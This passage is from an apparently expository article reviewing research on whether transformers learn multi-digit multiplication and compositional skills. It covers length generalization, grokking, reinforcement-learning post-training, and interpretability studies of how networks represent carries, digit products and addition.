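### Multiplying longer numbers than the training data contains

The high accuracies on nine-digit and 15-digit numbers are in-distribution results, so they do not demonstrate length generalization. Deng, Choi and Shieber trained a separate model for each size and tested it on that size. Shen and colleagues trained their network on numbers of up to 15 digits before testing it on 15-digit numbers. GPT-3's near-perfect scores within its trained range were also in-distribution, but on much smaller problems.

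Adding zeros even makes longer numbers harder for a network to handle, because a network trained on exactly five digits has not learned what a sixth would mean. Shen and colleagues tested generalization to longer numbers only on addition, where changes to the format extended a network's range from 10 digits to 12. With a plain scratchpad, the network left out digits of longer numbers and stopped after ten steps. GPT-3's scratchpad errors suggest that it makes a similar mistake.

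Researchers had already extended addition much further by spelling out the method in a prompt. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, argued that ordinary scratchpads leave the rule ambiguous. In 182 + 376, for example, the tens produce a carry and the ones do not, so a reader who did not know addition could conclude that a carry depends on the column rather than on whether the sum exceeds 9. When the prompt explained each carry in examples with five-digit answers, OpenAI's Codex (since withdrawn) was nearly perfect on problems with 19-digit answers. Putting the same error in every step of the examples reduced accuracy to almost zero, which shows that the model was following the prompt. In multiplication, the method cut errors to about a fifth, a smaller gain than in addition.

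In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) got much further with multiplication. They trained a six-layer transformer with 14 million parameters to multiply numbers of up to five digits, using examples with the steps written out. The model then solved slightly larger problems, and the researchers added its answers to the training data. They repeated this process, making one of the two numbers one digit longer each round.

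The obvious danger is that the model learns from its own mistakes. Without any filtering, it got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit products right after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues therefore used two filters, neither of which needs the correct answers:

- They discarded solutions much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, because the models often failed by skipping steps.
- They trained five models with different random starting conditions and kept a solution only if at least four of them agreed on it.

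On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the five models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the solutions that passed the agreement filter were correct. With both filters, the models multiplied pairs of six-digit numbers almost perfectly after seven rounds and pairs of nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. Training on a faster schedule, which added several sizes at once in later rounds, produced perfect test accuracy on pairs of ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds.

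| Method | Largest size with its accuracy | Largest size with correct answers supplied | Writes steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit chain of thought with a teacher | 5 × 5 digits, 96% | 5 × 5 | No |
| Implicit chain of thought with gradual removal | 9 × 9 digits, 99% | 9 × 9 | No |
| Added zeros and reversed digits | 15 × 15 digits, 84% | 15 × 15 | No |
| Self-improvement with filters | 10 × 10 digits, 100% | 5 × 5 | Yes |

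Only self-improvement produced a model that could multiply numbers longer than those it had been given correct answers for. The model went from five digits to ten by generalizing only a digit or so further in each round, and it had practised on ten-digit numbers by the time it got them right. Researchers also had to choose a schedule for increasing the difficulty, which is easy for multiplication but much harder for tasks without an obvious measure of difficulty.

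Self-improvement also depends on the written steps. Lee and colleagues report that a model trained on answers alone generalizes so poorly to longer multiplication problems that the process cannot start. They suggest that gradually removing the steps could solve this, but they did not test it.

### Combining facts that the model has only seen separately

Multiplication has few basic facts, and all the one-digit products appear many times in a model's training data. Other compositional tasks use many facts, some of which the model may never have had to combine with others. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this with made-up facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", for example, a model should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without first writing down "Michelle".

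Wang and colleagues created 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on many two-fact combinations, drawn from only 95% of the facts. They could then test it on in-distribution questions, which combined facts from the 95% in new ways, and on out-of-distribution questions, which combined facts from the remaining 5% that the model had only seen one at a time.

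The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy kept rising and became almost perfect after about 50 times as much training. This is grokking, the late improvement that Dziri and colleagues had hoped to see in GPT-3. But the model made no progress on out-of-distribution questions, even after two million steps.

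Wang and colleagues then examined the network and found a likely reason. The lower layers look up the first fact (who Barack's wife is), and the upper layers look up the second (when Michelle was born). The model can therefore use a fact as the second step only if the upper layers store it. Nothing in training pushes the model to store a fact there if it never appears as a second step, and the upper layers cannot use what the lower layers have stored.

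Two further experiments support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues made the lower and upper halves of the network share parameters, the model learned to answer out-of-distribution questions, although much more slowly than in-distribution ones. The standard network also succeeded out-of-distribution on a comparison task, such as saying which of two people is older, where it can look up both ages at once in the same layers. This task also uses two facts, so the failure on the earlier task comes from the chain of dependent look-ups and not simply from the number of facts.

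Long training was not always necessary. When the training data contained 18 combinations for every single fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new in-distribution questions before it had finished fitting the training data. This ratio determined how quickly the model generalized relative to how quickly it fit the training data. Adding more entities and facts at the same ratio made little difference.

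*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share parameters between layers and found that models that had not grokked used the same sequence of look-ups on in-distribution questions as models that had. With enough single facts and combinations in the training data, the models that had not grokked also applied what they had learned to new facts as well as those that had, without the long extra training. Some models that had grokked did not use this sequence. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not reliable evidence that a model has learned to combine facts step by step.

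### How many examples it takes to combine known steps

A model can also be very inefficient at learning to combine steps. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) compared how many examples a model needs to learn a whole task with how many it needs to learn the parts. They trained transformers with 150 million parameters from scratch, using Meta's LLaMA design, and tested them only on data from the same distribution as the training data.

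One task uses a shuffled list of made-up words that form a chain, in which each word starts with the last two letters of the previous word in the chain. The model has to follow the chain and, for each word it visits, write down the word to its right in the list. This combines three simpler tasks: following a chain, copying a list and copying it backwards. The model learned all three almost perfectly from 100,000 examples in total. With another 100,000 examples of the full task, it solved none of the full problems. It needed a million to solve 97% of them.

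Thomm and colleagues found the same pattern in two of the tasks from the 2023 paper. The model needed only 25,000 examples to learn the basic step for choosing non-adjacent numbers, but 200,000 examples of the full task to reach 99%. For multiplication, it learned addition and multiplication by one digit from 200,000 examples, but reached only 77% on the full task after 1.6 million examples.

Training on the simpler tasks that make up the full problem also helped surprisingly little. In the chain task, a model trained only on a million full problems reached 98% accuracy. The simpler tasks did seem to help when there was less data, since accuracy with 500,000 full problems was 93% with them and 74% without. But a model that simply reused what it had learned from the simpler tasks should have needed far fewer full problems.

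Training on intermediate results made a bigger difference. Thomm and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 28 million parameters, to predict intermediate results partway through its layers as well as the final answer. It learned the chain task from 300,000 examples, while the larger network, trained on the same number of examples without intermediate results, got nothing right. Implicit chain of thought has a similar advantage over training on answers alone, because its training examples contain information about the intermediate steps.

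Thomm and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that some tasks will always require far more examples than an ideal learner would need. They assume that a network learns nothing useful after memorizing its training examples, but Wang and colleagues' model improved from 9.2% to nearly 100% after that point, so the assumption does not hold for all transformers. The measured inefficiency doesn't depend on this argument.

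These experiments support the part of the 2023 conclusion that the multiplication successes do not contradict: ordinary training seldom finds the procedure. The people who trained the successful networks already knew how to multiply, and used that knowledge to choose the steps, the digit order or the sequence of problems. A model that learns from general text gets much less of this help, and nobody can provide it for a task whose solution they do not know.

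Even teaching a model each part of multiplication first may not be enough. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on one-digit products and small additions, then on picking out a digit, and then on joining digits together. Finally, they trained it on 1,800 complete multiplications of a four- to six-digit number by a single digit, with every step written out. The model correctly solved 42.1% of new problems of the same size, compared with 13.5% for a model trained only on complete multiplications. Part of the gain may come from a program that prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped too early.

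Before the final stage, the model did each part correctly at least 99% of the time. If it had kept that accuracy and its errors had been independent, it would have solved roughly 90% of five-digit problems. It solved fewer than half, so most of the errors probably came from failing to combine the steps in the right order and with the right values.

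## Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills

Ben Slama and Armetta's model learned by imitation, as GPT-3 did in 2023. It was trained to reproduce example answers or steps, token by token. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards those that reach the correct answer. Researchers have since tested whether this training teaches a model to combine skills it already has.

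### Practice with rewards

In a typical set-up, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, writing a chain of thought each time. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. A widely used version, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for all the attempts at that problem.

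Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out the steps, so the model can find a method other than the one taught in school. During training, the model continues from its own earlier steps, including wrong ones, as it must at test time. A model that imitates only correct scratchpads gets no practice recovering from mistakes. If double-checking or backtracking leads to more correct answers, reinforcement learning makes it more common.

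The drawback is that the model must succeed occasionally. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%.

Rejection fine-tuning lies between imitation and reinforcement learning. The model writes its own solutions, as in reinforcement learning, but researchers keep only the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. It is a useful comparison for reinforcement learning because both methods can use the same problems.

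### Skills practised separately

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, studied whether reinforcement learning produces mathematical skills that carry over to new problems. Dziri was one of the two senior authors. They built 40 problem generators and defined three tests:

- **Exploratory** problems are harder versions of the training problems. A model that has counted rectangles in an octagon might have to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
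- **Compositional** problems require two skills that the model has practised only separately.
- **Transformative** problems resemble the training problems, but the familiar method fails or becomes impractical.

In one compositional example, a model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961, and to find the real roots of a cubic polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

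To solve this problem, the solver has to realize that polynomials can share factors just as whole numbers can. Doing one trained task after the other would not work, because the only real root of the first polynomial is 1 and those of the second are 2 and −2, so they have no real root in common. Sun and colleagues chose problems that required combining skills in this way.

They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each test. The model did best on the exploratory tests. On logic grid puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In 2023, GPT-3 had failed on every puzzle larger than those in its scratchpad training. Qwen is a newer model that could already solve some of the puzzles, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

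Other exploratory gains were smaller. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained difficulty but by only 8 points on harder problems. For greatest common divisors, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%, but accuracy on the fifth was 3% even after training on the first four.

The compositional results were much weaker. Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%, but accuracy on combined problems mostly rose by about six points or not at all. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, while the polynomial example came from a pair that showed no gain. Accuracy on some of the separate skills was still low, which would limit any combination that needed them. On one pattern-matching task, for instance, it rose from 6% to only 22%.

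Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. In one such problem, the model must solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 after practising on cubics whose roots can be found by testing fractions. That method fails here, but substituting x = t − 2/t gives a quadratic equation in t⁵. On a matrix task, the model solved about 70% of the transformative problems before training. Training lowered this by 30 percentage points, probably because it reinforced a method that did not suit those problems.

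Sun and colleagues also found that models can introduce errors when they revise their work. In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had first reached the right answer in its reasoning and then changed it.

### Rewarding combinations

OMEGA's compositional training rewarded each skill separately but never a combination of skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that this explains the poor results. They tested the idea with 25 functions that alter a string of letters. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds the reversed string to the end. Applying them in that order turns "aab" into "ab" and then "abba", while the opposite order gives "aabbaa" and then "aba".

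The functions had meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, rejection fine-tuning taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. The researchers gave the model the definitions while it wrote solutions, then removed them from the training examples so that it had to remember them. In the second stage, they trained copies of the model in different ways and tested the copies on functions not used in that stage.

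| Second-stage training | Accuracy with two nested functions | With three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on combinations, much as in OMEGA. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. The model cannot have recalled these answers, because the second stage of training included neither the tested functions nor problems that combined more than two functions.

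Still, the model did not become fully reliable at combining functions. If errors are independent, 64% accuracy on pairs corresponds to 80% accuracy per function. At that rate, the model should have solved 51% of three-function problems, about twice what it managed. Some functions lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder and may explain part of the shortfall.

Yuan and colleagues used another language model to classify their model's mistakes on problems with three functions. Before the second stage, their model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread it in more than a third. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it no longer ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

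This is good evidence that the training changed how the model approached the problems, but some of the improvement may have come from undoing an effect of the first stage. That stage trained the model on about 116,000 solutions with one function each, which may have taught it to treat problems as if they involved only one.

### New skill or better selection

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If so, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. In the string experiment, it did so on problems with one or two functions, but on problems with five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

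Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found similar evidence in an artificial task in which a model simplifies strings of symbols. They knew everything in the model's pre-training data and could check every step it wrote. During reinforcement learning, the model first became more reliable at the basic steps and then began to merge several into one valid larger step. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on, but the improvement levelled off and the model produced many invalid shortcuts. They then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model found compressed solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

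The ability to combine steps can also carry over to another task. In Countdown, a solver must use given numbers to reach a target, as in 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown by rejection fine-tuning, but gave it reinforcement learning only on the string problems. Practising combinations of string functions raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%, while practising single functions raised it to only about 20%. A model that practised combining string functions without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely at Countdown.

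### Same starting point, different practice

The comparison between OMEGA and the string experiment is imperfect because they used different models and tasks. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied only the problems used for reinforcement learning. They started with a model trained on worked solutions to problems with three functions, then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or combinations of three. On new combinations of four functions, accuracy was 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after training on single functions and 42.6% after training on combinations.

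In another experiment, the model trained on worked solutions got 83% of the three-function combinations from its training right, but only 22% of new ones. The matching hypothesis predicts this kind of gap for imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the figures to 98% and 55%, which narrowed the gap, but the model still did much better on familiar combinations.

Kong and colleagues also removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning problems. Practising the missing functions alone did not restore accuracy on deeper combinations, but practising them within combinations did. Models did best on new problems when the worked solutions covered every function and the rewarded problems used combinations not found in those solutions.

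The advantage of practising combinations extends beyond strings. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used operations on lists, trees and other data structures. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might go on to delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

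Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested on sizes up to 30. Practice on single operations improved those operations but helped little or not at all with sequences, while practice on sequences improved both. Supervised training on written-out steps worked well at the trained sizes, but on larger problems it did much worse than reinforcement learning.

The hardest problems had branches, where the model had to work out several results separately and later merge them. A model trained on single operations did those almost perfectly, but its accuracy on branching problems soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Training on whole problems helped considerably, but accuracy still dropped sharply with size.

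He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on the chance of failure:

chance of failing the whole problem ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations as they occur in training, and C depends on how well that training covers the situations in a full problem. If it covers them in the right proportions, C equals the number of steps, so a model with a 1% error rate fails on at most 10% of ten-step problems. C is larger when a situation is rare in training. If a situation never occurs in training, such as several branches being ready at once, a low error rate on single operations doesn't guarantee a low error rate in that situation.

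### What the model needs before it starts

Rewarding models for solving combined problems did not always work. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this on chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems brought large gains if earlier supervised training had included two-problem chains, but none if it had covered only individual problems. The paper notes that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

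The results may conflict because the rewarded problems differed in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues began with problems that combined two functions, which their model could sometimes solve. A model that has never seen a chain and starts with chains of three to five parts may succeed too rarely to learn from rewards.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. Its models had to apply four string functions in a row, and reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Most of the improvement came from first giving the models supervised training on combinations, which brought accuracy to about 40% for the full set of functions. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. For functions that keep the string the same length, the figures were 48% and 61%.

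### The "mirage" experiments

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a much more negative result, using supervised training and no reinforcement learning. Their main experiments applied two operations to short strings of letters. F1 shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. The models learned to write the string after the first operation and then the final answer.

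Accuracy was 100% on combinations from the training data. When the training data included F1 twice, F1 then F2, and F2 then F1, but not F2 twice, answer accuracy on the missing combination was 0.01%, even though the written step was always right.

In one example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 copied that pattern when asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. Applying F1 again would have returned HUSP.

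Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down even under moderate changes. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that experiments on a model with about 600,000 parameters cannot support this conclusion about reasoning models. Such a model may be too small to separate the operations. It had also learned no human language, and its task left no room for switching between approaches, which Goedecke considers essential to reasoning.

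In a revised version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about size. They trained models of up to three billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two pre-trained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which scored 8.52% and 0.01% on new combinations. A lack of size or general pre-training therefore cannot fully explain the pattern. The objection about the task still applies, because these models also had to follow a fixed sequence.

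The choice of training examples probably causes much of the problem. When training omits the pair F2 followed by F2, every training example that begins with F2 continues with F1. A model can fit these examples by learning that F1 always follows F2, without using the second instruction. GPT-3's scratchpad training also allowed a similar shortcut. Such shortcuts are much less useful with Yuan and colleagues' 25 functions, which allow hundreds of ordered pairs, than with two operations, which allow only four.

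Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a small share of examples of the missing combination, about 0.015%, let a model learn it quickly. They regard this as a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. But such fast learning suggests that the model already had most of what it needed.

They support their account with a theorem that gives an upper limit on the error on test problems. The limit is the training error plus 2BΔ plus a small term for chance, where B is the largest possible error on a problem and Δ is the distance between the training and test data, from 0 to 1. If the test combination never appears in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. Every model meets this limit, including one that has learned both operations perfectly, so the theorem cannot explain why these models failed.

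### How far the test is from training

Even when training rewards a model for combining skills, its success depends on how the test differs from training. Adding a third or fourth function to a chain requires more of the same kind of step the model has practised. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown also learned to solve problems with more numbers and to build formulas with structures absent from training. The models did best when a formula divided its operations evenly between its parts, as in (a + b) × (c + d). Formulas with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)), remained difficult even at the same depth.

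Needing an unfamiliar skill is a bigger change. When He and colleagues tested their models on data with several dimensions and on problems told as stories about clinic appointments or space travel, accuracy improved only modestly. The polynomial problem in OMEGA goes further, because solving it requires recognizing that an idea familiar from whole numbers also applies to polynomials. Practice at carrying a result from one step to the next does not teach a model to make that connection.

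## What happens inside models that can and cannot multiply

An accuracy score shows whether a model's answer is right, but not how the model reached it. Dziri and colleagues had no access to GPT-3's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes its input, so they could not check whether it had recalled familiar pieces of a computation or worked them out.

With an open model, researchers can read the activations, change some of them and see how the answer changes. This can distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers. If a network stores the carry while multiplying, for example, researchers should be able to find it in the activations, and changing it there should change the next digit.

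### One design, two outcomes

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two small transformers of the same design, only one of which had learned to multiply four-digit numbers. Each had two layers with four attention heads per layer. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. After the heads, each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token's information separately.

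Both networks were trained from scratch on the same 80,800 problems, with all numbers written last digit first. One learned by implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes the written steps from the training examples. The other's examples contained only questions and answers. On new problems, the first got 100% right and the second under 1%.

The failed network still got about 81% of individual digits right, or roughly six and a half of the eight digits in each product. The one or two wrong digits made nearly every answer wrong. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, getting 80% of digits and about 1% of products right.

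### The running value

To look for the cause, Bai and colleagues worked out what a network has to know when it writes each digit. Call the digits of the two numbers a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, starting from the last digit, and the digits of the product c₀ to c₇. Column k of the product collects every one-digit product whose positions add up to k:

s_k = sum of all a_i × b_j with i + j = k

Adding the carry from the previous column, r_{k−1}, gives a running value, which Bai and colleagues write as ĉ_k:

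ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}

The last digit of ĉ_k is the answer digit c_k, and the rest is the next carry, r_k. For 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the columns are these:

| Column k | One-digit products | s_k | Carry in | ĉ_k | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
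| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The digits already written do not include the carry. In column 3 the running value is 49, but the network writes only the 9, so it has to recover the 4 some other way before it can write the next digit. Column 3 also depends on all eight input digits, through ten one-digit products in columns 0 to 3. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency, because the network must gather information from tokens spread across the question.

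They tested for it in two ways. First, they changed one input digit at a time and measured how much the network's scores for the output digits moved, using 1,000 problems for each pair of input and output digits. In the successful network, the inputs affected the outputs in the pattern that multiplication requires, but in the failed network, some of the earlier input digits did not affect the middle digits of the product as they should have.

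Bai and colleagues also fitted probes, simple formulas that try to predict a quantity from a network's activations. Each probe estimated the running value ĉ_k, for columns 2 to 6, as a weighted sum of the activations in the second layer. The probes were much more accurate for the successful network. This is good evidence that the running value is present in that network, but a probe cannot establish that the network uses it.

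### Storing and retrieving digit products

The attention heads show how the successful network could assemble the running value. At each token, a head in the first layer attends mainly to two digits, one from each number. The result stays in the activations at that token, where heads in the second layer can retrieve it later. Bai and colleagues describe the pattern as a tree, with pairs of digits as the leaves and an answer digit at the root.

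To produce c₂, the network needs the three products in its column, a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and the carry from the columns before it. The first-layer heads have already attended to a₂ and b₀ at the token for b₀, and to the other two pairs at the token for b₂. Two of the pairs that determine the carry, a₁ with b₀ and a₀ with b₁, are stored at the token for c₀. When the network produces c₂, the second-layer heads attend to these three tokens. The carry also depends on a₀b₀, but this product has little effect on c₂, and Bai and colleagues are unsure how the network obtains it.

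The heads themselves combine the two digits by weighted addition, not multiplication. If a head gives a share α of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other, its output is roughly αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are lists of numbers representing the two digits. The outputs for all 100 pairs form a Minkowski sum: ten clusters of ten points, with the points in each cluster arranged in the same shape as the ten clusters together. Each pair has its own place in that arrangement, so a later part of the network can turn the pair into its product.

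### Why the middle digits stay wrong

Under ordinary training, the network learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first and c₂ somewhat later, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. The outer digits are also easier to guess from a few inputs, as measured by relative information gain. Once the network had learned them, nearly all the remaining error came from the middle digits, but further training did not reduce it. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had reached a local optimum, a state that no small change to its parameters improves. The 12-layer network got stuck in the same way.

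They then tested this diagnosis by adding a training signal. At every answer digit, two heads in the second layer also had to predict ĉ_k through a simple formula, and the training procedure penalized the squared error:

total error = error on the next token + λ × error on ĉ_k

Here λ sets the weight of the extra signal. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without being given written steps. It again learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅. It formed a similar attention tree, although one of its heads also attended to all the digits needed for a column at once.

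This experiment shows that two layers are enough and that the problem was missing guidance during training. It is weaker evidence that distance was the cause, because the extra signal trains the network on what to compute as well as where to look, and a target of 49 is more informative than a target of 9. A better test of distance would be to rearrange the question so that the required digits sit closer together, without supplying the running value.

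Whether a model learns to multiply also depends on how the training examples are written and chosen. Models learned to multiply through ordinary training in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but not in Bai and colleagues' set-up.

### Is the long-range dependency real?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that researchers have misdiagnosed the difficulty. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves neighbouring digits. Wei calls the long-range dependency a mirage created by writing the problem as a line of text and having a transformer process it in a fixed number of layers.

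To support this, Wei arranged the problem as a grid in which no cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours. For two binary numbers, the cell in row i and column j starts with the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. In each round, the values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, which lines them up by place value. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after division by two and passes the carry to the next row. After about as many rounds as the numbers have bits, the first column contains the answer.

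A neural cellular automaton learned this rule. It is a tiny network that repeatedly updates every cell of a grid using only the cells around it. Wei's version has 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of two to six bits. It correctly solved every problem tested up to 4,096 bits, where the products have more than 2,400 decimal digits. Each test at the longer sizes used 50 pairs of numbers.

This is far better length generalization than any of the transformers trained to multiply have achieved, but the set-up did much of the work:

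- The grid already contains every digit product, so the network never has to find or multiply the right pairs.
- Training supplied the correct next state for each single round, starting from random stages of the calculation. The network had to learn one rule, without discovering a sequence of steps.
- Each cell's input included a signal for whether its value was odd or even, which in binary is almost the same as giving the answer digit.
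- The program rounded every cell to a whole number after each round, which removed small errors before they could build up.

Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, including three transformers with 6,625 parameters each, and all of them failed on numbers longer than those in training. According to Wei, all five learned to predict a single round perfectly and failed only when the rounds were repeated. This is hard to accept for at least one of them, which processed each cell in isolation and so had no information about what was about to arrive from a neighbour. The transformers were also very small, even compared with the small ones that other researchers have trained to multiply, so their failure is weak evidence of what a larger transformer could do with the grid.

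Wei's result shows that multiplication can be done with local steps alone. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' findings, because their networks read the numbers as text and had to collect digits from distant tokens. The carry still travels a long way in Wei's grid, but over thousands of rounds. A written scratchpad similarly replaces one large computation with many small ones. Wei acknowledges that the experiments cover only binary numbers and that computation grows with the cube of their length.

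### A bag of heuristics

The networks of Bai and colleagues and of Wei were built for multiplication. General-purpose language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers have found a different kind of mechanism in them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) examined four open models, including Meta's Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. For Llama3-8B, all the numbers in the problems were at most 1,000, so that each fitted into a single token.

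They mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on one problem, saved some of its activations, and inserted them while the model worked on another. If the answer shifts towards that of the first problem, the patched part matters. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads moved information about the numbers and the operation to the last token, and the feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network then produced the answer. About 200 neurons (individual values inside a feed-forward block) in each of those blocks, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

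Many of these neurons responded to a simple property of the problem. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether a number was even or had a certain pattern of digits. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raised the score of 158 a little, but no single neuron identified it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of simple rules a bag of heuristics. A program could match 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule.

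Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule applied to, and affected other problems less. Switching off the neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more. This makes it unlikely that the rules are merely a by-product of some other method.

In a sample of 100 problems, more rule neurons applied to the ones the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support. Nikankin and colleagues had expected the model to fail when too few rules applied. They also followed Pythia-6.9B, another open model, through its training. The rules accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

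They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. They also point out that people chose the rule categories, and that models that tokenize each digit separately might work differently.

### Numbers on a clock

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and also Llama3.1-8B, and described a method of addition that is more like an algorithm. On pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was 80.5% accurate, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

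In all three models, the activations for a number a are approximately a combination of nine terms: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The pair with period 10 works like a clock face with ten hours, on which 6, 16 and 26 point in the same direction. The pair with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. The linear term and the periodic terms together form a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix.

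Adding two numbers then amounts to moving a clock hand forward. On the ten-hour clock, moving 9 hours forward from 6 gives 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer.

To check that the model used this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced real activations with ones calculated from the nine terms. At the best layer, the calculated activations had 86% of the effect of the real ones on the score of the correct sum. For multiplying a number by 1.5, the figure was 66%, so the helix leaves out more of what the model uses for that task.

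Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the most important step of their account, the calculation that combines the helices, in the network. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also allow that the clock may be one of several methods.

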